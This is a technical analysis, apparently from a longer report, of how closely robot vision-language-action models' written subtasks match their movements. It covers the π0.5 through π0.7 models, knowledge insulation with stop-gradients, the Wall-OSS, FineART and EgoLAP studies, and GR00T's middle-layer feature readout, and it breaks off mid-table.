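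Sentence and movement can also agree and both be wrong. Black and colleagues mention that the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, which they attribute to the text stage becoming distracted. If they are right, the arm was carrying out what the model wrote, so the text would have matched the movement even though the movement was unhelpful. This is some evidence that the expert uses the subtask, but they don't report how often the robot did this.

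### Replacing the sentence, or leaving it out

Black and colleagues come closest to measuring the role of the text when they compare seven ways of supplying subtasks. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed, all in rooms that were not in the training data. Their standard protocol is ten trials per task, or 40 per policy.

| Variant | Text for the action stage at run time | Result |
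|---|---|---|
| Full π0.5 | Subtasks from π0.5 | Best |
| Implicit high-level | The original command only | Second |
| Human high-level | Subtasks from an expert person | Below both of the above |
| No web data | Subtasks from a π0.5 trained without web data | Significantly worse than full π0.5 |
| No verbal instructions | Subtasks from a π0.5 trained without the steering data | Significantly worse than full π0.5 |
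| No high-level | The original command only, with no subtask labels in training | Significantly worse than full π0.5 |
| GPT-4 | Subtasks that GPT-4 picks from a list of common labels | Worst |

The implicit variant is the most useful for interpreting the robot's sentences. It was trained with subtask labels but wrote none at run time, acting directly on commands such as "put the dishes in the sink". It still came second, ahead of the variant in which a human expert chose every step. Black and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of subtasks comes from training on them.

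Comparing pairs of variants roughly separates the effect of training on subtask labels from the effect of writing the subtask at run time. The implicit variant and the one without high-level data both act on the bare command, so the gap between them comes from the training labels. The full model and the implicit variant were both trained on those labels, so the gap between them comes from writing the subtask.

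Judging by the implicit variant's score, π0.5 can do most of what it does without writing a subtask. So when the full model writes "pick up the plate" and then picks up the plate, the match is weak evidence that the sentence guided the arm, because the arm may well have gone to the plate anyway. The score also bears on the conflict between the factorization and the printed loss. If the action stage had trained only on subtasks, a command such as "put the dishes in the sink" would be unfamiliar input, and the variant's second place would be surprising. The score is easier to explain if some training examples paired movements with the overall command, as the loss suggests.

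Even so, the GPT-4 variant is evidence that the expert responds to the subtask. Black and colleagues state that the variants use π0.5's full low-level process, so GPT-4 could affect the robot only through the labels it picked and when it picked them. If the expert ignored its text, the robot would have scored about the same with GPT-4's labels as with π0.5's own, but the GPT-4 variant came last, below the variant with no subtask. The simplest reading is that π0.5 doesn't need a subtask but responds to one if given, and that a poor one worsens its performance.

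The human variant, in which a person supplies the subtasks, fits this reading too. Black and colleagues included it as an upper bound, but the model outperformed it. They suggest that the text stage learns strategies that help the low-level policy succeed. A person may also be slower to switch to the next subtask or may phrase it in words less familiar to the model, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

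The π0.5 paper calls high-level inference critical for the dishes task because performance fell substantially without subtask labels in training, yet it also lists the dishes among the tasks less sensitive to the choice of high-level policy. These statements could both be true if the labels matter mainly during training. But π0.5 also did better on the dishes when it wrote its own subtasks than when GPT-4 wrote them, so the choice of model writing the text at run time must have made some difference.

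These scores don't measure how often the robot's actions match its text. In the dishes task, the robot earns one point for each item it picks up and another for each item it places in the sink, up to eight. It could write "pick up the cup" and take the plate, then write "pick up the plate" and take the bowl, and still finish with eight points. It could also try to carry out every sentence it writes and lose points because dishes slip from its gripper.

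Black and colleagues' language-following trials had most of what an agreement test needs. The robot faced five objects and had to move the one named in the command. The researchers placed that object farther away than the others, so a policy that couldn't interpret the command should pick correctly only about 20 per cent of the time. Comparing the robot's choice with the subtask the model wrote, as well as with the command, would have given an agreement rate. Replacing "scissors" with "tongs" in the subtask while keeping the images fixed would have tested whether the robot's choice depended on the subtask text.

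### π0.6 gives the action stage both texts

Physical Intelligence kept the written subtask in its next model, π0.6, but changed the factorization. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a larger backbone, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and an action expert of 860 million parameters, up from 300 million. A stop-gradient keeps the expert's training signal out of the backbone. The model still writes the subtask before the action and rewrites it less often than it computes new movements.

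For the continuous movement, their training objective contains the factor

π(a | o, ℓ, ℓ̂),

so the movement depends on the command and the subtask together. Amin and colleagues say that generating the action after the subtask effectively conditions the movement on it, but the command now offers a second source of the same information.

If a person asks for the cup and the model mistakenly writes "pick up the plate", π0.5's action stage, as factorized, gets information about the request only from the mistaken sentence. In π0.6, the action stage also receives the original request, so the robot may move to the cup. The person would probably prefer that, but anyone relying on the sentence would expect the robot to move to the plate. Access to both texts could therefore improve language following while reducing text-action agreement. This is an inference from the models' inputs, and Amin and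 colleagues don't measure the effect.

π∗0.6 is a version of π0.6 that improves through practice. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and its predictions are used to judge whether each recorded action was better than expected. The model receives the result as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It learns to distinguish better actions from worse ones by training on examples with both labels, and at run time it is given the positive label.

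Amin and colleagues put this label after the subtask and before the movement. Each token can depend only on earlier ones, so the label can change the movement but not the subtask. The model might write "pick up the coffee cup" and then move well after a positive label or clumsily after a negative one, and an observer who saw only the subtask could not predict which. The whole method, which also includes corrections from human operators, more than doubled the robot's completed tasks per hour for espresso drinks and varied laundry. Improvements of this kind, such as a firmer grasp or fewer pauses, are mostly too fine to express in a subtask.

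### In π0.7 the subtask becomes part of the prompt

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) makes the subtask one field in a longer prompt. In one example, the task is peeling vegetables and the subtask is picking up the peeler. The prompt also gives a speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, whether the robot is making a mistake, and a control mode. The backbone and the expert are about the same size as in π0.6. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company considers the training recipe, not the architecture, the decisive change.

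| | π0.5 | π0.6 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the subtask | The model that acts | The model that acts | A high-level policy with the same architecture, or a person |
| Text the movement depends on | Subtask in the factorization, command in the printed loss | Command and subtask | Command, subtask and details of how to do the task |
| Other guidance | None | None | Sometimes a picture of the goal |
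| When the subtask changes | Less often than the movement | Less often than the movement | In a separate process, alongside the movement |

A person can provide π0.7's subtasks by coaching the robot step by step. Ai and colleagues also fine-tune a copy of π0.7 on records of such coaching, so that it produces the next subtask from the observation, the task and the earlier subtasks. One set of weights then generates the subtask and another generates the movements, as in the π0 experiments with a separate planner.

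π0.7 can also receive its instruction as a picture. An image generator with 14 billion parameters takes the subtask and the current camera views and produces views of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The action expert can then attend to both the words and the picture. The robot requests a new picture when the subtask changes or after four seconds, but it doesn't wait for it. Each new chunk uses the latest subtask and the latest picture available. For a short time after a change, the prompt may therefore combine a new sentence with an old picture, and the movement may follow the picture.

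Ai and colleagues randomly leave out parts of the prompt during training so that the model can work without them. A quarter of the examples include a goal picture, and 30 per cent of those omit the subtask, so in at least 7.5 per cent of all examples the model learns to act with a picture but no subtask.

Leaving out part of the prompt also makes it possible to amplify that part's effect. In classifier-free guidance, the model computes a movement with and without the part, then pushes the result further in the direction of the difference. Suppose the predicted sideways velocity is 0.6 with the part and 0.5 without it. With a guidance weight of 2, the formula that Ai and colleagues give yields 0.6 + 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.8. They use guidance for the speed, quality and mistake fields. If the part were the subtask, the difference of 0.1 would directly measure how much including the sentence changes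 the movement, though not whether the change fits the sentence's meaning. They don't report this measurement.

### When the words contradict the habit

The π0.7 paper notes that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the recordings will often ignore language there and repeat the familiar behaviour. Ai and colleagues tested commands that go against the training data. In that data, the robot clears tables by putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, and they asked it to do the reverse. They also asked it to take food from the microwave to the fridge, having collected data only for the opposite direction.

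The company's earlier models struggled with these requests, and π0.7 did significantly better. It needed generated goal pictures to succeed at the microwave task, so the words had to influence the movement partly through an image. These tests measure language following, and their scores don't show which stage caused an earlier model's failure. The model might have written the habitual subtask and carried it out, in which case the text would have accurately warned of what the robot was about to do. Or it might have written the requested subtask but acted out of habit.

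The coaching experiments come closer to isolating the action stage because a person supplies the subtasks. Ai and colleagues had the robot load and unload an air fryer and toast a bagel, none of which it had practised. The earlier models performed very poorly even though they received each step as a plain instruction such as "open the air fryer", which Ai and colleagues attribute to weak language following. Lack of skill may also have contributed, since a robot can reach for the right handle and still fail to open the appliance. In either case, a correct instruction was a poor guide to what those robots would achieve with an unfamiliar appliance.

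π0.7 did much better with coaching, and better still with goal pictures. According to Ai and colleagues, simply asking it to perform such a long unfamiliar task would not have worked. When they trained the high-level policy on the coaching records, the robot roughly matched its coached performance on five new tasks without a person.

By contrast, π0.5 finished second in its comparison even without subtasks, although the models and tasks differ. Its training had included those household tasks, though not in those rooms, so a short command and a view of the scene may have been enough to determine most of the next steps. A robot cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer for the first time has no familiar routine to follow, so to succeed it has to use information in the subtask that the command and images don't supply. If this explanation holds, the movement depends most on the subtask when the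 task is unfamiliar, which is also when the robot is more likely to fail to carry it out. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 per cent for familiar tasks, but between 60 and 80 per cent when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is unfamiliar.

Developers outside Physical Intelligence can now change this balance. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of a service that lets them upload recordings, fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots. Fine-tuning on recordings of a single routine in a single workspace could weaken a model's use of its subtasks, so an agreement rate measured before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards.

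## How knowledge insulation stops the action expert's gradients

In π0, training on movement errors also changes the backbone, including the features the model uses to produce words, even though most of the early errors come from the action expert's random weights. Knowledge insulation, which Driess and colleagues introduced in 2025 and π0.6 also uses, stops the gradients of the expert's flow-matching loss from reaching the backbone, so that loss trains only the expert. The backbone learns from text and from movements encoded as FAST tokens. The method grew out of π0.5's two-stage training but needs only one stage.

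Blocking these gradients prevents an untrained action expert from degrading the robot's sentences, but it also keeps training from using the expert's movement errors to improve the features behind those sentences.

### One training step with and without the block

In a toy example, the backbone is a single weight, w = 1, and the expert is a single random weight, v = 3. The movement is the product vw, and the correct movement is 1, so the flow loss is (vw − 1)² = 4. The language head prints the right word when w is 1, so its loss, (w − 1)², is already 0 before the expert has learned anything.

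The gradient of the flow loss is 2v(vw − 1) = 12 for the backbone's weight w and 2w(vw − 1) = 4 for the expert's weight v. With a step size of 0.1, w falls by 1.2 and v by 0.4. The backbone's weight was already right, but it moves three times as far as the expert's because its gradient contains the expert's large random weight as a factor.

A stop-gradient, written sg, passes a value forward unchanged but has a derivative of zero. Applying it to w changes the flow loss to (v·sg(w) − 1)². The loss is still 4 and its gradient with respect to v is still 4, but its gradient with respect to w is now zero.

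| | w | v | Flow loss | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| After an ordinary step | −0.2 | 2.6 | 2.31 | 1.44 |
| After a step with the stop-gradient | 1 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 0 |

The ordinary step improves the movement slightly more because it can adjust two weights instead of one. The insulated model has to fit the movement with v alone, which is enough in this example. The distance between v and 1 shrinks by a fifth at each step, and after ten steps the flow loss is about 0.05 and the text is still perfect.

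The damage from the ordinary step need not last. If the builder trains on both losses, the second step brings w back to 0.83, and both losses are zero when w and v are both 1. But a real backbone starts with knowledge that the robot data and captions may never require, and if training overwrites that knowledge, no loss term restores it.

### Where the block sits

In the real model, the expert reads the backbone's keys and values in every layer, so Driess and colleagues put the stop-gradient there. Let b stand for backbone positions and a for action positions. Leaving out the mask, the attention weights for the action positions are

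[P_ab, P_aa] = softmax([Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ]),

where P_ab holds the weights on backbone positions and P_aa those on other action positions. The layer then averages the values:

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a.

Backbone positions attend only to one another, so their attention-weighted average is E_b = P_bb V_b. This has no stop-gradient, so the token losses train the backbone as usual.

The stop-gradient appears twice because a backbone weight can affect the movement through either the keys or the values. Keys influence how much attention the expert gives a word, and values determine what the expert gets from it. With a stop-gradient only on the values, the flow loss could still change the keys. The queries Q_a don't need one because the expert computes them with its own weights.

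Suppose an action position puts a weight of 0.25 on a word with value 2 and a weight of 0.75 on itself, with value 1. The result is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25, with or without the stop-gradient. Raising the word's value by 0.1 would raise the result by 0.025, and ordinary training uses this sensitivity to adjust the backbone to reduce the flow loss. With the stop-gradient, training treats the word's value as a constant, so the flow loss doesn't change the backbone through it.

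Despite its name, knowledge insulation blocks only the training signal, so the model's words can still affect its movements. If someone replaces the word and its value changes from 2 to 3, the result rises to 1.5, as it would without the block. Two models with the same weights, inputs and starting noise would compute the same movement even if only one had a stop-gradient. But training with the block leads to different weights, which can change how much the text affects the movement.

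### What the backbone learns from instead

Blocking the gradient is not enough by itself, because a backbone trained on captions and questions may lack features needed to control an arm. Suppose a feature u should encode the distance to a drawer handle, but web training has left it at 0. The expert multiplies u by its own weight v, so its output is 0 whatever v is, and training v cannot move the gripper.

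Driess and colleagues therefore call the stop-gradient sensible if and only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. FAST tokens provide that training. To predict the tokens for a reach towards the handle, the backbone needs features that encode where the handle is, and the expert can then use those features. The full loss for one example is

−Σⱼ Mⱼ log p(token j+1 | tokens 1 to j) + α M_act ‖(ω − a) − f(x(τ))‖².

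This is π0.5's sum of a token loss and a flow loss, where Mⱼ selects which tokens count and M_act determines whether the flow loss counts. A captioned photograph has no movement data, so M_act is 0 and only the caption's tokens count. For a robot recording, the FAST tokens and the flow loss both count, as do any words annotators wrote to describe the next step.

Without a stop-gradient, the backbone's gradient is the sum of a token term and α times a flow term, so the builder has to choose an α that balances movement against text. In the toy model, α = 10, the value used for π0.5, would raise the flow gradient on w from 12 to 120. With insulation, the backbone gets only the token term and the expert only the flow term, so α no longer has to balance the two. Driess and colleagues set α to 1. Any other value would only rescale the expert's gradient, much like a change in its step size.

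As in π0.5, the attention mask keeps the FAST tokens and the continuous actions from attending to each other, so the model can't predict one by copying the other. Even a noisy action can reveal much of the correct one. If the correct action is 0.6 and the noise is −1, the noisy action at τ = 0.9 is 0.44, and a model with access to that value could predict the token with little use of the camera images. HybridVLA, an earlier model that also trains on both tokens and continuous actions, lets its tokens attend to the noisy actions. It did much worse than the insulated model in the drawer test below.

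Predicting every movement twice adds about 20 per cent to the computation in training.

### Tests on robots

Driess and colleagues retrained the competing designs on their own data. Five of them isolate the main ingredients:

| Design | What trains the backbone | Does the expert's gradient reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | Flow loss | Yes |
| π0-FAST | FAST tokens | There is no expert |
| Joint training | FAST tokens, web data and flow loss | Yes |
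| Frozen backbone | Nothing | No |
| Knowledge insulation | FAST tokens and web data | No |

The fairest test of the stop-gradient is to compare knowledge insulation with joint training, because they differ only in whether they use it. Knowledge insulation also differs from π0 in its use of tokens and web data, so comparing those two doesn't isolate the stop-gradient's effect.

In the drawer task, a one-armed robot in an unfamiliar room had to open a drawer, put three objects in it and close it, for up to five points. Knowledge insulation scored highest. The jointly trained model and π0 both had trouble following the instructions. π0-FAST followed them well but moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer. Driess and colleagues report 0 per cent performance for the frozen backbone, citing this task and shirt folding.

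Physical Intelligence ran only ten trials per task for each policy. In its own account of the work, the p-value comparing insulation with joint training is 0.049 on the drawer task, below the customary threshold of 0.05, and 0.083 on shirt folding, above it. The evidence that the stop-gradient itself improves performance is therefore weaker than the evidence for the whole recipe.

The table bussing results add to that doubt. The robot had to sort 12 objects into a bin for dishes and a bin for trash, following spoken-style commands. Among models trained on a single type of robot, insulation did best, but joint training also did well. π0-FAST followed the commands but took twice as long, while π0 struggled to follow them. Among models trained on many types of robot, joint training completed less of the task than insulation.

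The difference in training speed was much larger. On table bussing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance, even though both use the same kind of expert to produce continuous movements. The insulated model learned about as fast as π0-FAST, so the FAST tokens probably account for most of the gain. Replacing them with simple bins made the model worse, but it still performed better than one trained on continuous actions alone.

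Two public benchmarks show smaller differences. On tabletop tasks with the DROID robot, insulation scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each plus or minus 0.09, so the ranges for insulation and π0 mostly overlap. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the insulated model trained only on the benchmark's data scored slightly below π0 in all four suites where both have listed results. The gap was 0.4 points on the long tasks (84.8 against 85.2 per cent) and at most 1.6 points in any suite. Starting from the model trained on many robots raised the insulated model's score on the long tasks to 85.8 per cent, still well below the 94.5 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts its actions in parallel.

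The web data, like the stop-gradient, partly protected the backbone. When Driess and colleagues removed this data (captions, picture questions and similar examples) from training, the insulated model completed slightly less of the bussing task. Command following suffered most in joint training, where nothing else protected the backbone. With the web data included, the jointly trained model could follow commands well even without a stop-gradient. In another test, a mobile robot had to put objects it had not seen in training into an open drawer. Physical Intelligence reports that the web data helped most there, and that the stop-gradient helped significantly when that data was missing.

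Driess and colleagues also ruled out input format as the reason π0 performed worse. π0 normally receives the robot's joint positions as continuous numbers, while the insulated model receives them as text. They tested both models with both formats, and π0 was worse with either one.

These results fit the claim that the expert's gradients damage the backbone's knowledge of language, but the tests measured only what the robots did. A robot that ignores "spoon" might have lost the concept, or it might still encode the word while its expert relies on the image. Physical Intelligence hypothesizes something closer to the second possibility, that the gradients interfere with language processing and the model picks up other correlations first. Driess and colleagues concede that even with insulation, language following is far from perfect, probably because correlations in the training data still lead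 the model to ignore instructions at times.

### A comparison with the opposite result

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*. Their model, from X Square Robot, has a 3-billion-parameter backbone and about a billion more parameters for movement. Like the insulated models, it learns from action tokens, picture-and-text data and flow matching, but the flow-matching gradients reach the backbone. They call this co-training.

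To test the choice, Yu and colleagues trained four versions for 70,000 steps each and ran them on five tasks with real robots. Only the backbone was pretrained. Training included picture-and-text data in every version.

| Version | Do action tokens train the backbone? | Do flow gradients reach it? | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full co-training | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Stop-gradient first, then co-training | Yes | In the second stage | 49.6% |
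| Flow only | No | Yes | 36.6% |
| Stop-gradient | Yes | No | 31.9% |

The stop-gradient version, which Yu and colleagues equate with the method of Driess and colleagues, did worst on every task. Its backbone kept learning from action tokens and image-text data, so it should have been harder to beat than a version with a frozen backbone. Its flow loss fell more slowly than in full co-training and ended higher, so Yu and colleagues conclude that the action expert underfitted.

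The warm-up version, which shielded the backbone from the action expert's gradients at the start of training and let them through later, scored 7.4 points lower than the version that let them through from the start. This is a problem for the simplest argument for insulation, that most of the harm comes from the expert's random weights early in training. If that were true, the warm-up version should have done at least as well. But it had fewer steps of full co-training within the same 70,000, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the early shielding did harm or only left less time for co-training.

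Their gradient measurements suggest how both groups could be right. After the early part of training, flow matching contributed only about 5 per cent of the update to the Wall-OSS backbone, and its gradient pointed in broadly the same direction as the one from the action tokens. In the toy model, an expert gradient with a twentieth of its original weight would move w from 1 to 0.94 instead of −0.2, and the text loss would rise to only 0.0036. A gradient that small may tune the backbone's features for movement without disturbing its words, though one as strong as the toy model's original could wreck them. This remains a guess, because Driess and colleagues don't report the corresponding share for their joint-training model.

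The two studies also differ in other ways. Wall-OSS uses Qwen2.5-VL as its backbone instead of PaliGemma. Its action tokens come from a learned tokenizer, which in a separate test on four tasks raised average progress from 29.3 per cent with FAST to 48.1. Its flow loss compares denoised actions instead of velocities, which is equivalent to multiplying the usual loss by (1 − τ)² and so gives little weight to actions with little noise left. Its expert has perhaps three times as many new parameters to train as π0's. An insulated expert of that size might need more than 70,000 steps, and a longer run could show whether the gap closes.

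The two groups also measured different things. Task progress is a score for how far a robot gets through the stages of a task, so a robot can lose points for a clumsy grasp as easily as for choosing the wrong object. Yu and colleagues tested how well the backbone answers questions about pictures, which Driess and colleagues had inferred only from robot behaviour. All four versions scored nearly the same, with the stop-gradient version marginally ahead, so in that setting the expert's gradients did hardly any of the damage that insulation is meant to prevent.

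A stop-gradient does not block every source of damage to the backbone. The finished Wall-OSS model scored 15.0 points lower than its original backbone on a general test of questions about real-world pictures, though it scored 21.8 points higher on locating objects from the robot's viewpoint. In trial runs, Yu and colleagues had found that the action-token loss could substantially reduce such scores if the training data contained too few questions about robot scenes. An insulated backbone receives the same loss, so it can lose general knowledge by learning to predict movements, even when the expert has no influence on it.

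### Insulation in FineART and LabVLA

Other groups adopted the stop-gradient in 2026 anyway. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabVLA*, used it in a robot policy for simulated laboratory work such as moving beakers and pressing heater buttons. They first train a 4-billion-parameter backbone to predict FAST tokens, then attach an action expert and train it with flow matching, using a stop-gradient to reduce interference with the backbone. The expert therefore starts with a backbone that already has features for movement, rather than one trained only on captions. LabVLA had the highest average success rate of the policies they tested on LabUtopia, a benchmark of laboratory tasks, but that result reflects the data, backbone and training order as well as the stop-gradient.

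Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, offer a more direct test. Their dataset contains 1,718 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot, with a written description for every subtask. They started from the released weights of π0.5 and trained four versions, with and without subtask labels and with and without insulation. Each version then made 25 attempts at each of six tasks. The average success rates were:

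| | With insulation | Without insulation |
|---|---|---|
| With subtask training | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| Without subtask training | 26.0% | 17.3% |

The average was higher with insulation in both rows, by 3.3 and 8.7 points. Choghari and colleagues put the standard error of each average at about 3 to 4 points, so the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 5 points if the attempts are independent. The 3.3-point gain is well within that error, and the 8.7-point gain is suggestive evidence that insulation helps.

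The pattern is clearest in the two tasks least like the training data, putting a cup on a saucer and sorting tools. With subtask training, insulation doubled the average success rate from 12 to 24 per cent. Without subtask training, insulation raised it from 8 to 10 per cent. On towel folding, which was in the training data, the insulated version with subtask training did worse than the uninsulated one, succeeding 32 per cent of the time compared with 44. Choghari and colleagues conclude that both subtask training and insulation are necessary for preserving general knowledge, but 50 attempts per version on the unfamiliar tasks are few for such a strong claim.

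These runs started from π0.5, so they presumably inherited an expert that already produced useful movements. If so, random expert weights, the original reason for insulation, would explain little of the gain. In the Wall-OSS comparison, where the expert was new, the stop-gradient did badly. Together, the two studies fit poorly with the idea that insulation mainly protects a backbone from an untrained expert. Insulation may also protect against a trained expert that adapts too closely to familiar scenes, but neither study tests this.

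Another FineART test shows that a robot can follow language closely without insulation. Told to put a donut in the left, middle or right bin, an uninsulated model with subtask training succeeded in all 25 attempts. One without subtask training succeeded in 8 and put the donut in the wrong bin in the other 17. The expert's gradients reached the backbone in both models, so the subtask labels made the difference.

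### What the block does to words and movements

None of these comparisons measures how often a model's text agrees with its actions, so it is still unclear whether insulation brings the two closer together.

One reason to expect closer agreement is that insulation preserves the backbone's distinctions between words. If the backbone has separate features for "plate" and "cup", the expert's early errors can't blur them. The language head can then name the right object, and the expert can learn the matching reach from the same clean features. The expert has to adapt to the backbone's representation of the scene, which the language head also uses to produce the sentence. Without insulation, the flow loss could change those features in a way that helps the arm's movements but makes the language head less accurate, as happened to w in the toy model.

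The expert can also learn a bad habit without any change to the backbone. Suppose the subtask is "pick up the cup" and the expert keeps reaching for the nearest object, a plate. The flow loss penalises the reach and changes the expert's weights, but leaves the backbone's features for "cup" unchanged. If those features are sufficient to name the cup but too weak to locate it, the expert's training can't strengthen them. The FAST-token loss might, since predicting those tokens also requires the cup's position. But it stops changing the features once the tokens are right, and FAST rounds away fine detail that the continuous movement may need.

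Without knowledge insulation, the action expert's gradients change features that the model also uses to produce words. They don't correct the model's sentences, because the flow loss doesn't compare the movement with any sentence the model wrote. The changes might bring words and movements closer together or make the words worse, depending on how much the two tasks have in common.

In an insulated model, the backbone learns to write words and predict FAST movement tokens with the same weights, so the movement it predicts might well fit its sentence. But the robot executes the action expert's movement instead, so an agreement test that decoded the FAST tokens would measure the wrong movement.

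In *EgoLAP*, Zha, Grover and colleagues (2026) take the separation further. They train a backbone on recordings of human hands and robots to write "language actions", such as "move forward 3 cm, rotate clockwise 14 degrees, and close gripper", sometimes with a physical explanation of why the motion makes sense. A stop-gradient prevents the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, and the attention mask prevents the expert from attending to the written motion or the explanation. At run time, the model doesn't generate the text.

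The written motions are useful as training targets. On a two-armed robot whose layout differed from every robot in the training data, EgoLAP averaged 80.1 per cent task progress, 2.3 times as much as versions trained with other action representations. But replacing "forward" with "backward" in the model's text could not change the movement, because no connection leads from that text to the expert. If someone had the model write out its next motion, the sentence would look like a description of the coming movement, accurate to the centimetre. As with MM-ACT's plans, any agreement between the text and the arm's movement would come only from what the two outputs share.

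Zha and colleagues also train the text against motion. A language action has a fixed grammar, so a program can extract its distances and angles and score them against the recorded movement. They use that score as a reward to improve the backbone while the expert's weights stay fixed. This makes the sentence describe the demonstrator's movement more accurately, but the model's own expert may move differently. A reward for agreement would have to compare the sentence with the expert's movement instead.

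The FineART models would allow a direct test of how insulation affects the agreement between a model's text and its movements. Two of them write a subtask before they move and were trained on the same recordings with the same labels, but only one has the stop-gradient. In the tool-sorting task, an experimenter could record the bin each model names and the bin its arm then heads for. The insulated model succeeded more often on that task, at 28 against 12 per cent, but it may have named the right bin more often, carried out its own sentences more faithfully, or gripped the tools better. Only carrying out its sentences more faithfully would make its text a better guide to its movements.

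## How GR00T reads motion from the middle of a language model

EgoLAP can generate a text description of its next motion, although its action expert never receives the text. GR00T, a series of open models for humanoid robots from the chip maker NVIDIA, generates no text when it moves. Its action module takes features from a layer partway through the language model. The layers that would turn those features into words come later, and in the newest version the software deletes them before the robot runs. An observer can still question the same language model separately, but the answer isn't used to produce the movement.

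### From camera image to sixteen actions

*GR00T N1* (Bjorck, Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of GR00T, which has 2.2 billion parameters. Of these, 1.34 billion belong to the backbone, NVIDIA's vision-language model Eagle-2. The backbone turns each camera frame into 64 image tokens and processes them together with a written description of the task.

The action module is a diffusion transformer. Like π0's action expert, it is trained with flow matching, and its published equations have the same sign mismatch.

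The diffusion transformer alternates between two kinds of attention. In self-attention blocks, the positions for the noisy actions and the robot's joint state exchange information with each other. In cross-attention blocks, those positions supply the queries, and the backbone's features supply the keys and values. π0's expert attends to the backbone's keys and values at every layer, whereas all of GR00T's cross-attention blocks use the output of a single backbone layer. Bjorck and colleagues prefer this arrangement because it lets them choose the two networks' architectures separately.

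The backbone runs at 10 Hz on an NVIDIA L40 graphics card, and the action module produces actions at 120 Hz. Generating a chunk of 16 actions takes 63.9 milliseconds, which allows about 16 chunks a second, so the 120 presumably counts single actions. At those rates, the module produces 12 actions for each reading of the scene. Bjorck and colleagues found that four denoising steps worked well on all their robots, although N1's settings file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 16 steps.

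NVIDIA calls the backbone System 2 and the action module System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. In its launch post, NVIDIA describes System 2 as planning the actions and System 1 as translating the plan into movement. The backbone produces no text, so any plan it forms exists only in its hidden states, not in writing that an observer could read.

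### Why the twelfth layer

N1 takes its features from the backbone's 12th layer. Bjorck and colleagues found that using a middle layer gave faster inference and a higher success rate than using the final layer, but they don't report numbers for the comparison.

The model runs faster because it can stop computing at layer 12. The parameter count suggests that NVIDIA removed the later layers altogether. According to the launch post, the language model inside Eagle is SmolLM-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, but Bjorck and colleagues count only 1.34 billion for the whole backbone, including the vision encoder.

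The GR00T paper doesn't explain the higher success rate. One plausible reason is that the last layers of a language model specialise in predicting the next word. The exact position of a handle matters little for that prediction, so those layers may lose spatial detail that the arm needs.

The action module has no access to anything the language model would compute after layer 12. Suppose an apple and a green pear lie on a table, and the instruction is to put the red fruit on a plate. At layer 12, the features slightly favour the pear, by 0.5 to 0.4. A later layer connects "red" with the apple and adds 0.3 to the apple's score. The language head would then print "apple", by 0.7 to 0.5, while the action module would start from the features that favour the pear. The action module has 16 layers of its own in N1 and may well still identify the apple, but it has to do so without the later layers'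 output.

A written sentence can affect the movement even when the action module reads from a middle layer, because each word that a language model writes becomes part of its input and passes through all the layers, including the twelfth. If GR00T wrote "pick up the apple" before it moved, the action module could read the features of those words at layer 12, much as π0.5's expert reads a subtask. GR00T doesn't write a sentence first, so its movement can't be influenced in this way. A person or a separate planner can still influence the movement by changing the instruction, which is part of the input.

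### What NVIDIA freezes and what it trains

Bjorck and colleagues describe the two modules in their abstract as "jointly trained end-to-end". They later write that they kept the language component of the backbone frozen during both pre-training and post-training, the stage that adapts the model to a particular robot.

The appendix doesn't make fully clear which parts of the model are frozen. It lists the vision encoder and the diffusion transformer as unfrozen and the "text tokenizer" as frozen, but a tokenizer is usually a fixed procedure for splitting text, with no weights to train. The released settings file is clearer. It turns tuning off for the language model and on for vision.

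Calling the training "end-to-end" is still defensible because the error in the movement can reach the vision encoder. The encoder sits below the language layers, so the error signal has to travel back through twelve frozen layers to get there. A stop-gradient at the readout would block that signal, but freezing the layers only keeps their own weights from changing.

This makes training more demanding. On a single A6000 graphics card, Bjorck and colleagues could fine-tune with up to 200 examples at a time when they trained only the diffusion transformer and the small networks around it, but only up to 16 when they also trained the vision encoder.

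A frozen language model can therefore start to produce different words because its input from the vision encoder changes. For example, the vision encoder might output 0.5 for the distance to a cup, which the frozen language layers double to 1.0. The language head prints "far" if the result is above 0.8 and "near" otherwise. The action module multiplies the same result by 0.3 and moves the gripper forward by 0.3, but the correct movement is 0.1. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the vision encoder's output is 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.24. A training step with a step size of 0.5 lowers that output to 0.38, which the language layers double to 0.76. The movement is now closer to correct, but the language head prints "near" instead of "far".

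N1's loss has no term for words that could correct such an error. It does have a term for locating objects. During training, the model has to predict the position of the object that the instruction refers to, and Bjorck and colleagues take the correct answer from a separate object detector. A linear layer on top of the backbone's final features makes the prediction. If the centre of the apple lies 168 pixels from the left and 112 from the top of a 224-pixel image, the target is (0.75, 0.50). A prediction of (0.65, 0.50) incurs a squared error of 0.01. The total is

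L = L_fm + L_det,

where L_fm is the flow-matching loss and L_det is the detection loss.

The detection loss trains the backbone's visual features to show where the named object is, which should help the action module find it. But neither this loss nor the action loss compares the movement with the predicted position.

### From N1 to N1.7

NVIDIA has changed the backbone with each release since N1, but the action module still reads from an intermediate layer.

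| | N1 | N1.5 | N1.6 | N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
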